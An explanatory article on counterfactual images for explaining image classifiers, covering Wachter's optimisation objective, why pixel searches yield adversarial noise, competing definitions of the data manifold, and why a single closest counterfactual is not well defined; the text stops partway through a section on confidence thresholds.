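# On-manifold counterfactual images: what they are, how they are found, and why there is no single right one

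## What is a counterfactual image, and why should it look real?

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture that answers a "what if" question about it. Usually the question is what would have to change for an image classifier to label the picture differently. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label with some degree of confidence. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable to their users, compute counterfactual images because nobody could tell from a list of a network's millions of internal values why it made a particular decision.

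A saliency map, a more traditional tool, highlights the regions of a picture that weighed most in the decision. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where such a map is not enough. Suppose every circle in the training pictures is twice as large as every square, and the classifier has learned to tell them apart by size. A saliency map can only highlight the object, while a counterfactual would show a larger square labelled "circle", which reveals that the classifier relies on size.

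A recurring example in this subject comes from Dombrowski and colleagues, who trained a classifier to separate blond people from everyone else in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. It labelled 94% of the test pictures correctly. They then altered one portrait that it labelled "not blond" in two ways, and the classifier labels both results "blond" with high confidence. One result looks identical to the original, and subtracting the original from it leaves only unstructured noise. The other differs from the original in ways that a person can see and describe. Much of the technical work on counterfactual images aims to produce the visible change and avoid the noise.

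### Two questions under one name

"What if this person were blond?" can mean "What change to the picture would flip the classifier's label?" or "What would the camera have recorded if the person's hair had been blond that day?" People call an answer to either question a "counterfactual image".

*Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) examines a classifier that sorts faces into male and female. The search for images that would flip the label repeatedly gave men blond hair and darkened women's hair. These edits show how the classifier makes its decisions, rather than what makes a person male or female. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Their classifier switches from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair gets darker, but also when the face gains a beard. The bearded face is wrong as a picture of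 the same person with dark hair, but it is useful evidence about the classifier because it exposes a reliance on beards that the user would want to know about.

Anyone with access to the classifier can test such claims directly by running it again. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), many of the edits that turned "young" into "old" suggested that a frown could change the label. The researchers made this kind of change in real life, and the classifier's prediction changed.

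No such test exists for the question about the person, because nobody has the photograph that the camera would have taken. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) generates CelebA portraits under interventions such as do(blond hair = 1), a notation from causal inference for setting one attribute from outside and letting its consequences follow. The researchers showed people ten pairs of pictures, each with an edited portrait and an unedited reconstruction by the same model, and asked which one was edited. Across 66 responses, the average was 5.15 correct out of 10, about what guessing would give. The edits looked natural, but a convincing blond face may still have the wrong eyebrows for this person. Settling such details requires assumptions about which features produce which others, and a structural causal model states them as equations with hidden random inputs.

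### Wachter's objective

Most methods for flipping a label descend from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which was mainly about people and institutions rather than pictures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted to give people something useful after an automated decision. Their main example is a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan on £45,000. They borrowed from philosophy the idea of finding the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently.

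Such a counterfactual statement requires no knowledge of causes. In a footnote, Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. The trust does depend on the birthday, whether or not astrology is valid. They also distinguish their proposal from work on fairness, where researchers imagine the same person with a different race or sex and require the decision to stay the same. Wachter and colleagues instead look for changes that would alter the decision.

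Written as an optimisation problem, the proposal is

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 \;+\; d(x,x').$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, and f_w is the trained classifier, whose weights w stay fixed. The target score is y′, for instance 1 for "blond". The squared difference is the classification loss, which is zero when the candidate gets exactly the target score. The last term, d, measures how far the candidate is from the original, and λ sets how much the loss counts relative to that distance. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. This works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights.

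Later papers differ in where they put λ. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) keeps it on the loss, while *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2022) puts it on the distance, so a larger λ holds the image closer to the original.

The choice of distance d can change the counterfactual even when the network and the input stay the same. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their admission test (LSAT) score and their race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, a test score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would bring the prediction down to the mean. With plain squared distance, the search set the student's race to 0.3, although the data set codes race as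 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search lowered the grade average to 1.5 and the test score only to 38.4. They then switched to a distance that divides each variable's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and adds up the results. With this distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the test score fell to 34.

In a table with three columns, a researcher can spot an impossible case, such as the student with a race of 0.3, and forbid it. But nobody can write out the corresponding rules for a grid of pixels.

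### Why a search over pixels returns noise

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains roughly 200,000 numbers, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out. The simplest search starts from the original and repeatedly nudges all of them in the direction that raises the score of the target class, the label one wants:

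$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x}\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where f_t is the classifier's confidence in the target class t and η is the size of the step. For small changes, each number contributes its own slope times the amount by which it moves. If all n of them move by the same tiny amount ε, each in its helpful direction, the score rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(|g_1|+|g_2|+\dots+|g_n|\bigr),$$

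with g_k the slope for the k-th number. When n is near 200,000 that sum can be large even though no single pixel has moved enough for an eye to notice. Repainting the hair would mean changing thousands of pixels by a lot, which the distance term makes expensive. The noise is therefore no malfunction of the search. It is a good solution to the problem as written.

An image of this kind is an adversarial example, meaning that its label changes although a person would still see the same thing in it. DeepFool, a method from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, and Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two problems with using such results as explanations. The usual distance functions favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space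 of real-images". They argued that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the original. They also thought that researchers needed a better description of data like natural images before relying on counterfactuals for such data.

Changing the distance function does not help much. Goldwasser and Hooker note that a penalty favouring few altered pixels would rule out a simple change in lighting, since lighting affects the whole picture.

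Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this problem to training. A classifier learns only from real images, so training doesn't determine how its score changes in directions that lead away from them. The gradient in those directions is close to arbitrary, and a search that follows it soon leaves the region of real images. They tested this on a toy problem in which the data lie on a known curve, a helix in three-dimensional space, with one class on each half. Over 1,000 successful searches, following the gradient in the ordinary coordinates ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 when searching in coordinates learned from the data. There is no known curve for photographs, so the helix illustrates the mechanism more than it proves anything about faces.

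The noise can also be visible. Theobald and colleagues ran the pixel search on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, using a robust classifier, meaning one trained to keep its label under small worst-case changes to the pixels. Such a classifier may help because, according to several studies cited by Zaher and colleagues, the gradients of robust models line up better with what people perceive. The search stopped when the target class reached 99% probability or after 500 steps. Many of several dozen attempts failed to give a convincing result. In the example they show, a 5 that should have become a 1 turned into a noisy shape that resembles no digit. Robust training may reduce the problem, but it did not remove it even on these simple images.

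### Restricting the search to plausible images

Almost every way of filling a grid with pixel values produces something that looks like television static, and only a tiny fraction produce pictures of faces. According to the manifold hypothesis, these pictures lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along this surface might turn the head or lighten the hair, while moving off it adds static.

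The usual reply to the noise problem is to confine the search to that surface. Bender and colleagues give the standard form:

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here 𝓜 is the data manifold, and f is now a score that is positive for the original label and negative once the label has flipped. The label must flip, whereas Wachter's formula includes the flip only as a weighted loss term. The counterfactual must also lie on the manifold, a condition that Wachter's formula lacks. In their experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues went beyond a flip and required the target class to reach a confidence of 0.99.

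The distance d is also now measured along the surface. Rotating a handwritten digit slightly changes many pixels a great deal, but it barely moves the digit along the surface of plausible digits. Similarly, the distance for a change of hair colour can be small even when the pixel-by-pixel difference is large.

A counterfactual image should look real partly because a person has to interpret it, and people can't interpret noise. The classifier will also mostly be used on real photographs, so users need to understand how it behaves on those. The noisy image still flips the label, though, and it is the more important discovery for someone defending the classifier against attack.

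Bender and colleagues caution that explaining a classifier has a different goal from editing an image. An editor wants a high-quality image, but an explanation should show the features the classifier uses, so a rough picture that exposes a reliance on the background is more useful than a beautiful one that hides it. Realism is also a less definite requirement than the symbol 𝓜 suggests, because researchers define membership of the manifold in competing ways, and because even a perfectly plausible image can flip the label for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

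### Generators, and the usual measurements

No equation exists for the manifold of faces, so methods use a generator instead. A generator is a model trained on real images that turns a code, or random noise, into an image. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. An encoder, or a separate search, finds a code that makes the generator approximately reproduce a given photograph, and changing that code changes the picture. In StyleGAN, a widely used family of face generators, the code is 512 numbers long by default, according to Goldwasser and Hooker. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, usually work with as many numbers as the image itself, so a short code is common but not essential. Current methods still use a generator. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) and *CLEAR* (2026) both steer theirs with feedback from the classifier while the image is being formed.

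Three measurements recur in the experiments. The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the label as intended. A useful method needs a high flip rate, but a high rate is little evidence that a method is useful, because adversarial noise also flips labels very reliably. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, such as counterfactuals and real photographs, by passing both through a neural network and comparing the averages and spread of the resulting features. Lower is better. Because FID describes whole sets, it can't show whether any single image looks real. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two individual images through a network's features to approximate how different they look to a person. A small value between the original and the counterfactual indicates a light edit. The DiME experiments also used LPIPS to compare several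 counterfactuals of one photograph and measure how much they varied.

An image can do well on all of these and still misrepresent the classifier. A counterfactual's fidelity is how accurately it shows what the classifier responds to. Bender and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had focused on small changes and image quality rather than fidelity.

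## What does it mean for one image to be on the data manifold?

A definition of the data manifold should settle simple cases, such as the CelebA portrait and the two altered versions that Dombrowski and colleagues made of it. A good definition would include the original photograph and the visibly different blond edit, but exclude the noisy copy, even though it looks identical to the original. It would also exclude a heavily blurred copy, since real portraits in the collection don't look like that.

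Researchers use several definitions, and each goes wrong on at least one picture of this kind.

### Surfaces with and without thickness

In the strictest reading, the manifold is a smooth surface inside pixel space, and an image belongs to it only if it lies exactly on that surface. A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume, just as a line on a page has no area. Noise from the camera's sensor, or the rounding of brightness to whole numbers, therefore pushes almost any photograph off it. Both the original portrait and the noisy copy fail this test.

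Dombrowski and colleagues give the surface some thickness. They write the set of plausible images as

$$S=\Bigl\{x_{\mathcal D}+x_\delta \;\Big|\; x_{\mathcal D}\in\mathcal D,\;\; x_\delta^{\alpha}\in\bigl(-\tfrac{\delta}{2},\tfrac{\delta}{2}\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where 𝒟 is the thin surface and each pixel value α may deviate from it by less than δ/2. The width δ stands for the noise that real data contain.

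The photograph now belongs to S if δ is large enough to cover its sensor noise, but adversarial noise is also tiny at every pixel. Suppose sensors shift pixel values by up to two brightness levels, so δ/2 has to be slightly more than two. A clean portrait would then stay in S after an adversarial change of one level to every pixel. Measuring the total deviation as a straight-line distance does not help, because n changes of size ε have length ε√n whether a sensor or a search produced them. A smaller δ would exclude the altered portrait, but it would exclude ordinary photographs too. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem about searches in latent space avoids this choice by letting δ shrink to zero.

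### The range of a generator

Many papers replace 𝒟 with something computable. Zaher and colleagues define the data manifold as the range of a generator g, the set of all images g(z) it produces from codes z. If g is smooth and every small change to the code changes the image, this range is a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the code has numbers.

How much we learn from an image being in the range depends on the generator. With a normalizing flow, we learn nothing about whether the image is on the data manifold. A flow is a generator built from invertible steps, and its code has as many numbers as the image, so it can turn any image into a code and recover the image exactly. Its range therefore includes both the noisy copy and television static.

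Dombrowski and colleagues nevertheless write that a well-trained flow maps, to a very good approximation, only onto S. Their claim is about probability. They show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and generated images is below ε, a generated image falls inside S with probability greater than 1 − ε. Because all real images lie in S, the divergence is at least −log q(S), where q(S) is the probability that a generated image lies in S. So q(S) is at least e^(−ε), which exceeds 1 − ε. Every image outside S still has a code, and a search can reach it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that noisy copies lie very close to their originals in pixel space but far from them in the flow's latent space, and they take the distance between the codes as a sign that the copies are off the manifold.

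A generator with a short code has the opposite fault, because it leaves out most real photographs. StyleGAN makes each image from 512 numbers, so its outputs cover only a tiny part of pixel space, and a real photograph will rarely match one of them exactly. Methods therefore replace the photograph with an approximate reconstruction. Dombrowski and colleagues note that, for generators of this type, the search for a matching code is not rigorously guaranteed to succeed. If an image must be a possible output of the generator to count as on the manifold, the original portrait would probably not qualify, even though anything the generator produces would, however odd it looks.

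This causes a contradiction in the work of Zaher and colleagues. If the manifold is the range of g, a search over codes cannot leave it, because every code yields a point in the range. Yet they describe the outputs of two earlier latent-space methods as "off-manifold", including an unnaturally long face with distortions under the chin and a leaf with a cusp that real leaves lack. The defects may be real, but the generator produced both images, so both are on the manifold under this definition. Zaher and colleagues also compare distances in the features of a robust network, where the two earlier methods scored 2.78 and 2.86 on face photographs and the new method scored 0.22. Those distances run from each counterfactual to its original, so they measure the size of the change rather than the distance from the manifold. Zaher and colleagues seem to use "off-manifold" to mean "unlike real data",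 which their definition does not capture.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a similar difficulty. It says that generators keep counterfactuals inside the data distribution, but also that counterfactuals near a classifier's decision boundary often fall outside it. Its example is a handwritten digit that is classified as a 6 although it lacks the key features of a real 6. Both statements can be true if they refer to different populations, since the digit might be plausible as handwriting in general and still be a very unusual 6.

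### Density, and why the densest image is unusual

Instead of asking whether a generator can produce an image, one can ask how probable the image is. A flow assigns every image the density

$$q(x)=q_Z\bigl(g^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

which is the density of its code multiplied by a factor for how much the flow stretches or squeezes space at that point. An image would then be on the manifold if its density exceeded some threshold.

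A threshold of this kind only makes sense if the surface has some thickness. If all real images lay exactly on a surface with no volume, they would have no ordinary density over pixel space, and comparing densities of different dimension is not meaningful, according to *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024).

The ranking of images by density also depends on how the data are represented. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a positive number x with density e^(−x), which ranks smaller values higher. If we rewrite each value as y = e^(−x), the density of y is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so all values rank equally even though the underlying data are the same. Storing the same portraits on a different brightness scale could change their ranking in the same way.

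A more serious problem is that the densest image may be one that the distribution practically never produces. The Gaussian distribution shows this most clearly, and many generators draw their codes from it. Take a code z of n independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is

$$p(z)=(2\pi)^{-n/2}\,e^{-\|z\|^2/2},$$

which is greatest at z = 0. The squared length ‖z‖² is a sum of n squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). A typical code therefore has a length of about √n, and for large n this length varies by only about 0.7. With 512 numbers, nearly every code has a length between 20 and 25. The code at zero is e^256 times as dense as a typical one, a factor of about 10^111. But the chance of drawing a code even half as long as usual, or shorter, is below one in 10^70.

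The explanation is volume. The space available at distance r from the centre grows as r^(n−1), so the lengths follow a distribution proportional to

$$r^{\,n-1}e^{-r^2/2},$$

with its peak at √(n − 1). Density is highest near zero, but there is almost no room there.

Something similar happens with pictures. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for high-density images in diffusion models. Such a model normally adds fresh randomness at each denoising step. Partway through, the researchers stopped adding it and followed the remaining equation to a finished picture. In theory, this finds the densest image compatible with the half-finished one only when the data are Gaussian. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the result had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples they compared it with, at each noise level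 they tried.

They then applied the method to larger images, including faces from the FFHQ collection. When they left out the randomness only near the end, the images came out blurred. When they left it out earlier, they got something like cartoon drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons. From very noisy starting points, they got blank images.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real FFHQ photographs and found that this always raised the likelihood, with stronger blur raising it more. They measured the amount of information in each picture by the size of its compressed PNG file. Across 1,344 images, smaller files went with higher likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. Six out of every seven of these images had been blurred, some severely, so the correlation may well be weaker among ordinary portraits. If blurring also raises the likelihood under a model of CelebA,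 any threshold low enough to include a photograph will also include its blurred copy.

### Typicality, and realism for a single image

Typicality replaces "dense enough" with "about as dense as usual". For a sequence x of N symbols from a distribution P, the usual version requires

$$\left|-\tfrac{1}{N}\log P(x)-H\right|<\tau,$$

where H is the entropy, the average information per symbol, and τ is a small tolerance. As N grows, the probability that a random sequence meets this condition approaches 1. Real images should therefore almost always pass, and a heavily blurred one should fail for being too dense.

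Theis shows that unrealistic examples can also pass the test. Every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has the same probability, so ten tails in a row are as typical as a mixed sequence. In the Gaussian case, the condition restricts only the length. A list with √n in one place and zeros everywhere else has the usual length, but as a picture it would be a flat field with one extreme pixel. The blurred portrait would probably also pass if someone added just enough static to lower its density to the usual value.

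Theis argues that density and typicality answer the wrong question. They describe how x would rank if it came from P, whereas the question about a single image is whether it came from P at all. He proposes a score that he calls a universal critic:

$$U(x)=-\log P(x)-K(x).$$

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A high score means that x is unrealistic. For 1,000 fair coin tosses, with logarithms to base 2, the first term is always 1,000. If the result is all heads, a program of perhaps 50 bits can print it, so the score is about 950. A sequence with no pattern needs a program of roughly 1,000 bits, so its score is near zero. In effect, the formula compares P with every other process that a program could describe, giving more weight to simple ones. A flat grey picture gets a high score despite its high density, because a very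 short program can produce it.

The noisy portrait is harder to detect. A program could produce it by running the adversarial search on an ordinary portrait, but the program would have to contain the classifier's millions of weights. For one image, describing the program would probably take more bits than it saves, so this program would not help detect the copy. Theis also defines the score for a batch of images, where the alternative process has to be described only once for the whole batch. A large collection of noisy copies should therefore be easier to detect than a single copy, which may be impossible to judge reliably on its own.

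No algorithm can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file is a rough substitute. Earlier generative models had often assigned higher probability to images from another data set than to images from the one they were trained on. Theis reports that Serrà and colleagues (2020) almost eliminated this problem by subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-probability. The correlation that Karczewski and colleagues found suggests why this works, since file size seems to account for much of the variation in likelihood. The substitute is useful for sorting existing images, but a counterfactual search would have to optimise against it, and Theis points out that weaknesses in such measures often appear only under optimisation. He leaves open whether anyone can make a compression-based score robust enough for that.

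His approach also makes the choice of P explicit. A handwritten digit is realistic as an MNIST image but not as a natural photograph. The claim that a portrait is "on the manifold" is incomplete unless it specifies the population, which could be all faces, CelebA portraits or blond people in CelebA.

People can also judge a picture without a formula. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024) adopts a distinction between factual realism, the absence of distortion or artificial construction, and psychological realism, the plausibility of the content. The blurred portrait shows a plausible person but is visibly distorted. The noisy copy seems realistic in both senses because viewers cannot tell it from the photograph, so human judgement accepts a picture that the manifold requirement should exclude. People are better at spotting odd faces and misshapen leaves than this kind of noise. They also remember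 what they have seen, as Theis notes, and would soon notice if a generator always returned the same convincing face. A score that rates each picture separately cannot detect this repetition, while FID can only be used to rate whole sets.

### One surface or several?

All of this assumes that real images lie near a single surface. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that image data more often form several separate surfaces with different numbers of dimensions. One can gradually turn a handwritten 2 into any other 2, and every stage will still be a 2. On the way from a 2 to an 8, some stages will probably be neither digit. An 8 may also vary in more ways than a 1. They write the set of possible images as

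$$\operatorname{supp}(\mathbb P^*)=\bigsqcup_{\ell=1}^{L}\operatorname{cl}(\mathcal M_\ell),$$

a union of L connected surfaces 𝓜_ℓ, with their edges included, that do not touch each other. The ordinary manifold hypothesis is the special case in which they all have the same dimension.

The gaps matter for the range of a generator. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, and the codes of ordinary generators form a connected set. If the real images come in separate pieces, the generator has to produce some bridging pictures that belong to none of them. Brown and colleagues prove a precise version of this and turn it into a test. They trained one autoencoder (an encoder and a generator trained together) on a whole data set, then trained a separate one for each class with the same total computing budget. They reasoned that better results from the separate models would point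 to gaps between the classes. As a control, they split the images into random groups, which gives the same number of extra parameters. They also tried groups of similar images, or clusters. Their FID scores, for which lower is better, were as follows:

| Autoencoders | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all images | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
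| One per random group | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| One per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One per cluster | 11.4 | 35.3 | 97.6 | 139.2 | 134.3 |

The results for the digits of MNIST, the clothing of Fashion-MNIST and the objects of CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis well. The results for the house numbers of SVHN do not, since the random groups did better than the classes and the scores varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the results much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class, but splitting by cluster improved them. The test is also indirect, because generating only trousers is easier than generating all clothing, and this could improve a model's score even if no gap separated trousers from skirts. Brown and colleagues consider a real gap the simplest explanation.

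Their other evidence concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which images can vary. On a surface with m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point brings in about 2^m times as many neighbours, so the distances between neighbouring images reveal m. Brown and colleagues obtain their estimate from

$$\frac{1}{\hat m_k}=\underset{i,\,j}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\bigl[\log T_k(x_i)-\log T_j(x_i)\bigr],$$

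where m̂_k is the estimate, T_j(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours considered. The mean covers every image x_i and every j from 1 to k − 1. On a surface with many dimensions, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the differences between the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

The researchers applied the estimator to each class separately. The estimates differed widely between classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not in SVHN, and changing k made little difference. The estimator is known to give values that are too low when there are few images, which is a concern for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Later work still distinguishes a union of surfaces from a single surface, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites these results as evidence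 for a union.

If the hypothesis is right, some counterfactuals have to cross a gap. When a 2 is changed into an 8, both can be realistic, but the intermediate images may not be. Changing hair colour probably doesn't involve such a gap, because real people have every shade between dark and blond. Brown and colleagues tested object and digit classes rather than facial attributes, so their results don't settle whether portraits have these gaps.

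### Directions along the surface

It can be easier to judge whether a small change stays near the manifold than whether a whole image lies on it. At each point, a surface with m dimensions has a tangent space, a flat space of the same dimension containing the directions in which a small move stays close to the surface. In a portrait, lightening the hair slightly should be a move roughly within the tangent space, while adding static should point almost entirely out of it.

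Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used this idea to study why some saliency maps look meaningful and others look like noise. Such a map assigns a number to every pixel, so it is also a direction E in pixel space. They measured how much of it lies in the tangent space T_x:

$$\frac{\|\operatorname{proj}_{T_x}E\|_2}{\|E\|_2}.$$

The result is 1 if E lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if E is perpendicular to it. A random direction in a pixel space of d dimensions scores about √(m/d).

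They generated their own data so that they would know the tangent space exactly. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST and used it to generate new digits of 32 by 32 pixels from codes of ten numbers. These images lie on a ten-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the generator's derivatives give the tangent space at each image. A random direction scores about 0.1. The gradient of an ordinary classifier, the simplest kind of saliency map, averaged 0.31, and multiplying the gradient by the pixel values raised this to 0.40. A robust classifier's gradient reached 0.68. In terms of squared length, about a tenth of the ordinary gradient lies along the surface, compared with almost half of the robust one. This helps explain why a pixel search tends to return noise, and why robust training reduces the problem without removing it.

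Bordt and colleagues then asked people which maps looked more meaningful. When they split maps of the digits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, participants preferred the part along the surface in all 580 judgements. This result needs some caution because every direction in this tangent space mixes ways the generator can redraw a digit, so projecting almost any map into it, even a random one, would tend to produce digit-like strokes. Comparisons between complete maps avoid this problem, and participants still clearly preferred the map with the larger share along the surface, choosing it 315 times to 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged 217 times to 36 that the gradient multiplied by pixel values highlighted the object better than the plain gradient, which has a smaller share along the surface on average.

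The measure becomes useless for generators with long codes. If the code has as many numbers as the image, every direction counts as tangent and even random noise scores 1, just as every image lies in the range of a flow. Bordt and colleagues therefore needed short codes, which limited how realistic their images could be. Tangent directions also describe only small changes. Turning dark hair blond requires moving far along a curved surface, and a straight line in a tangent direction will generally leave it before the hair is blond.

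## Why is there no single closest counterfactual?

Even if the disputes about the data manifold were settled and we had an exact formula for it, that formula alone would not determine a single closest counterfactual. Dombrowski and colleagues define the counterfactual as "the closest point" to the original in the set of plausible, on-manifold images that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence. But there may be two closest images, infinitely many, or none. When there is exactly one, it still depends on several choices that the formula would not settle.

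### Two nearest points on a circle

Suppose each image is just two numbers, and the data manifold is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The original image is the point (1, 0), and the classifier gives the target label to every point whose first number is at most 0.5.

If we ignore the manifold, the nearest point with the target label is (0.5, 0). That point lies inside the circle, so no real data look like it. On the circle, the target region begins 60 degrees away from the original in either direction, at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). These two points are equally far from the original, whether we measure along the curve or in a straight line.

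The restriction to the manifold causes this tie. In the plane, the target region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A closed convex region has exactly one nearest point in straight-line distance, but the part of the region that lies on the circle is a curved arc, which can have more than one.

Exact ties are rare. Here only an original at exactly (1, 0) has one, and on smooth surfaces with an ordinary path-length distance, the originals with ties generally make up a set of zero volume. But near a tie, a small change in the original can change which point is closest. If we move the original 5 degrees upwards, the upper point is 55 degrees away and the lower one 65, so the upper point is closer. If we move it 5 degrees downwards, the lower point is closer. These two originals are 10 degrees apart, but their counterfactuals are 120 degrees apart,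 and the same could happen with originals a thousandth of a degree apart. Two photographs of one person, taken a second apart, might therefore get quite different counterfactuals even though the method worked correctly both times.

Practical searches may not find the closest point. Dombrowski and colleagues' search starts at the original's code, follows the gradient of the target confidence, and returns the first image above the required confidence, without comparing distances. If confidence rises as the first number falls, the point on the circle with the lowest confidence is (1, 0). The slope along the circle is zero there, so the search has no direction to follow until a rounding error pushes it one way or the other.

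Zaher and colleagues look for a geodesic, which is a locally shortest path along the surface. They begin with a path from the original to an arbitrary example of the target class, then shorten it and pull its endpoint towards the original. Suppose the original is at 5 degrees and the example is at −100 degrees. A method of this kind would probably settle on the lower point, 65 degrees away, even though the upper point is closer, because small adjustments to the path would not reach the upper point.

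### Different distances, different explanations

Near-ties would matter less if everyone agreed on how to measure distance. Take the classifier of Bender and colleagues, for which darker hair and a beard both count against "blond". Let h be the amount of darkening and b the amount of beard, and suppose that the label flips when

$$h+0.5\,b=1.$$

Darkening alone flips the label at h = 1, and a beard alone flips it at b = 2. Suppose also that every combination of the two looks plausible, so that the manifold rules none of them out. The closest counterfactual then depends on the distance:

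| Distance to minimise | Hair h | Beard b |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, √(h² + b²) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the changes, h + b | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with hair three times as costly, 3h + b | 0 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance with hair three times as costly, √((3h)² + b²) | 0.31 | 1.38 |

With straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual is a mixture, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two moderate ones. With a sum, it is whichever single change flips the label at the smaller distance. In the second row that is hair, at 1 compared with 2 for a beard. In the third row it is a beard, still at 2, compared with 3 for hair. If each unit of hair change counts exactly twice as much as a unit of beard change, both distances are 2 and so is that of every mixture of them, which gives infinitely many closest counterfactuals.

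Somebody who sees only the darker hair would conclude that the classifier works sensibly, and somebody who sees only the beard, that it has learned something irrelevant. Both pictures are accurate evidence about the classifier, but each leaves out half of its rule.

One could set the weights from the data, as Wachter and colleagues did when they divided each change by the variable's median absolute deviation. The result then depends on the population, since beards vary much more among men than in a collection that includes women. The method also fails if more than half of the people in the collection have no beard, because the median absolute deviation of b is then zero and the formula divides by it.

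For images, the usual way to build a distance is to assign a cost to each small step and add up the costs along a path. Zaher and colleagues write the length of a small step v in latent space as

$$\sqrt{v^{\top}J^{\top}G\,J\,v}.$$

The matrix J contains the generator's derivatives and converts a change of code into a change of pixels. The matrix G determines how much each change of pixels adds to the distance. If G is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary pixel distance. Other choices of G compare the features that a network computes from the images, and some of these networks are selected because their features agree better with human perception. The closest point on the same surface can differ depending on which distance is used.

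A search with no distance term in its objective still depends on a choice of distance. The gradient search of Dombrowski and colleagues has no such term, but Zaher and colleagues point out that it still treats latent space as flat. In the hair and beard example, if the code consists of h and b, the gradient leads straight from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), the first row of the table. If the code stores 3h instead of h, the same search ends at (0.31, 1.38), the last row. Both codes describe the same pictures, so the endpoints differ only because the scale of the code acts as a hidden distance.

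Even a flow that models the data perfectly would not determine a single closest counterfactual. Dombrowski and colleagues define the distance between two images as the straight-line distance between their codes in the flow's latent space. For example, in a flow whose codes have two numbers, the original might have the code (1, 0), and two candidates with the target label might have the codes (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their distances from the original are 1 and about 1.41, so the first candidate is closer.

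We can now rotate every code around the centre by an angle that varies smoothly with its distance from the centre. The angle is zero at distance 1 and half a turn at distance 2. The Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the centre, which the rotation doesn't change, so the codes still follow the same Gaussian. A flow with these rotated codes gives every image the same density as before. But the first candidate now has the code (−2, 0), which is 3 away from the original, and the second candidate is now the closest. Flows are usually trained to maximise the density of real images, so this training cannot favour either version.

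### How confident, and in which label?

Dombrowski and colleagues write the set of acceptable counterfactuals as

$$S_{t,\Lambda}=\{x\in S \mid t=\operatorname{argmax}_j f_j(x)\ \text{ and }\ f_t(x)>\Lambda\}.$$

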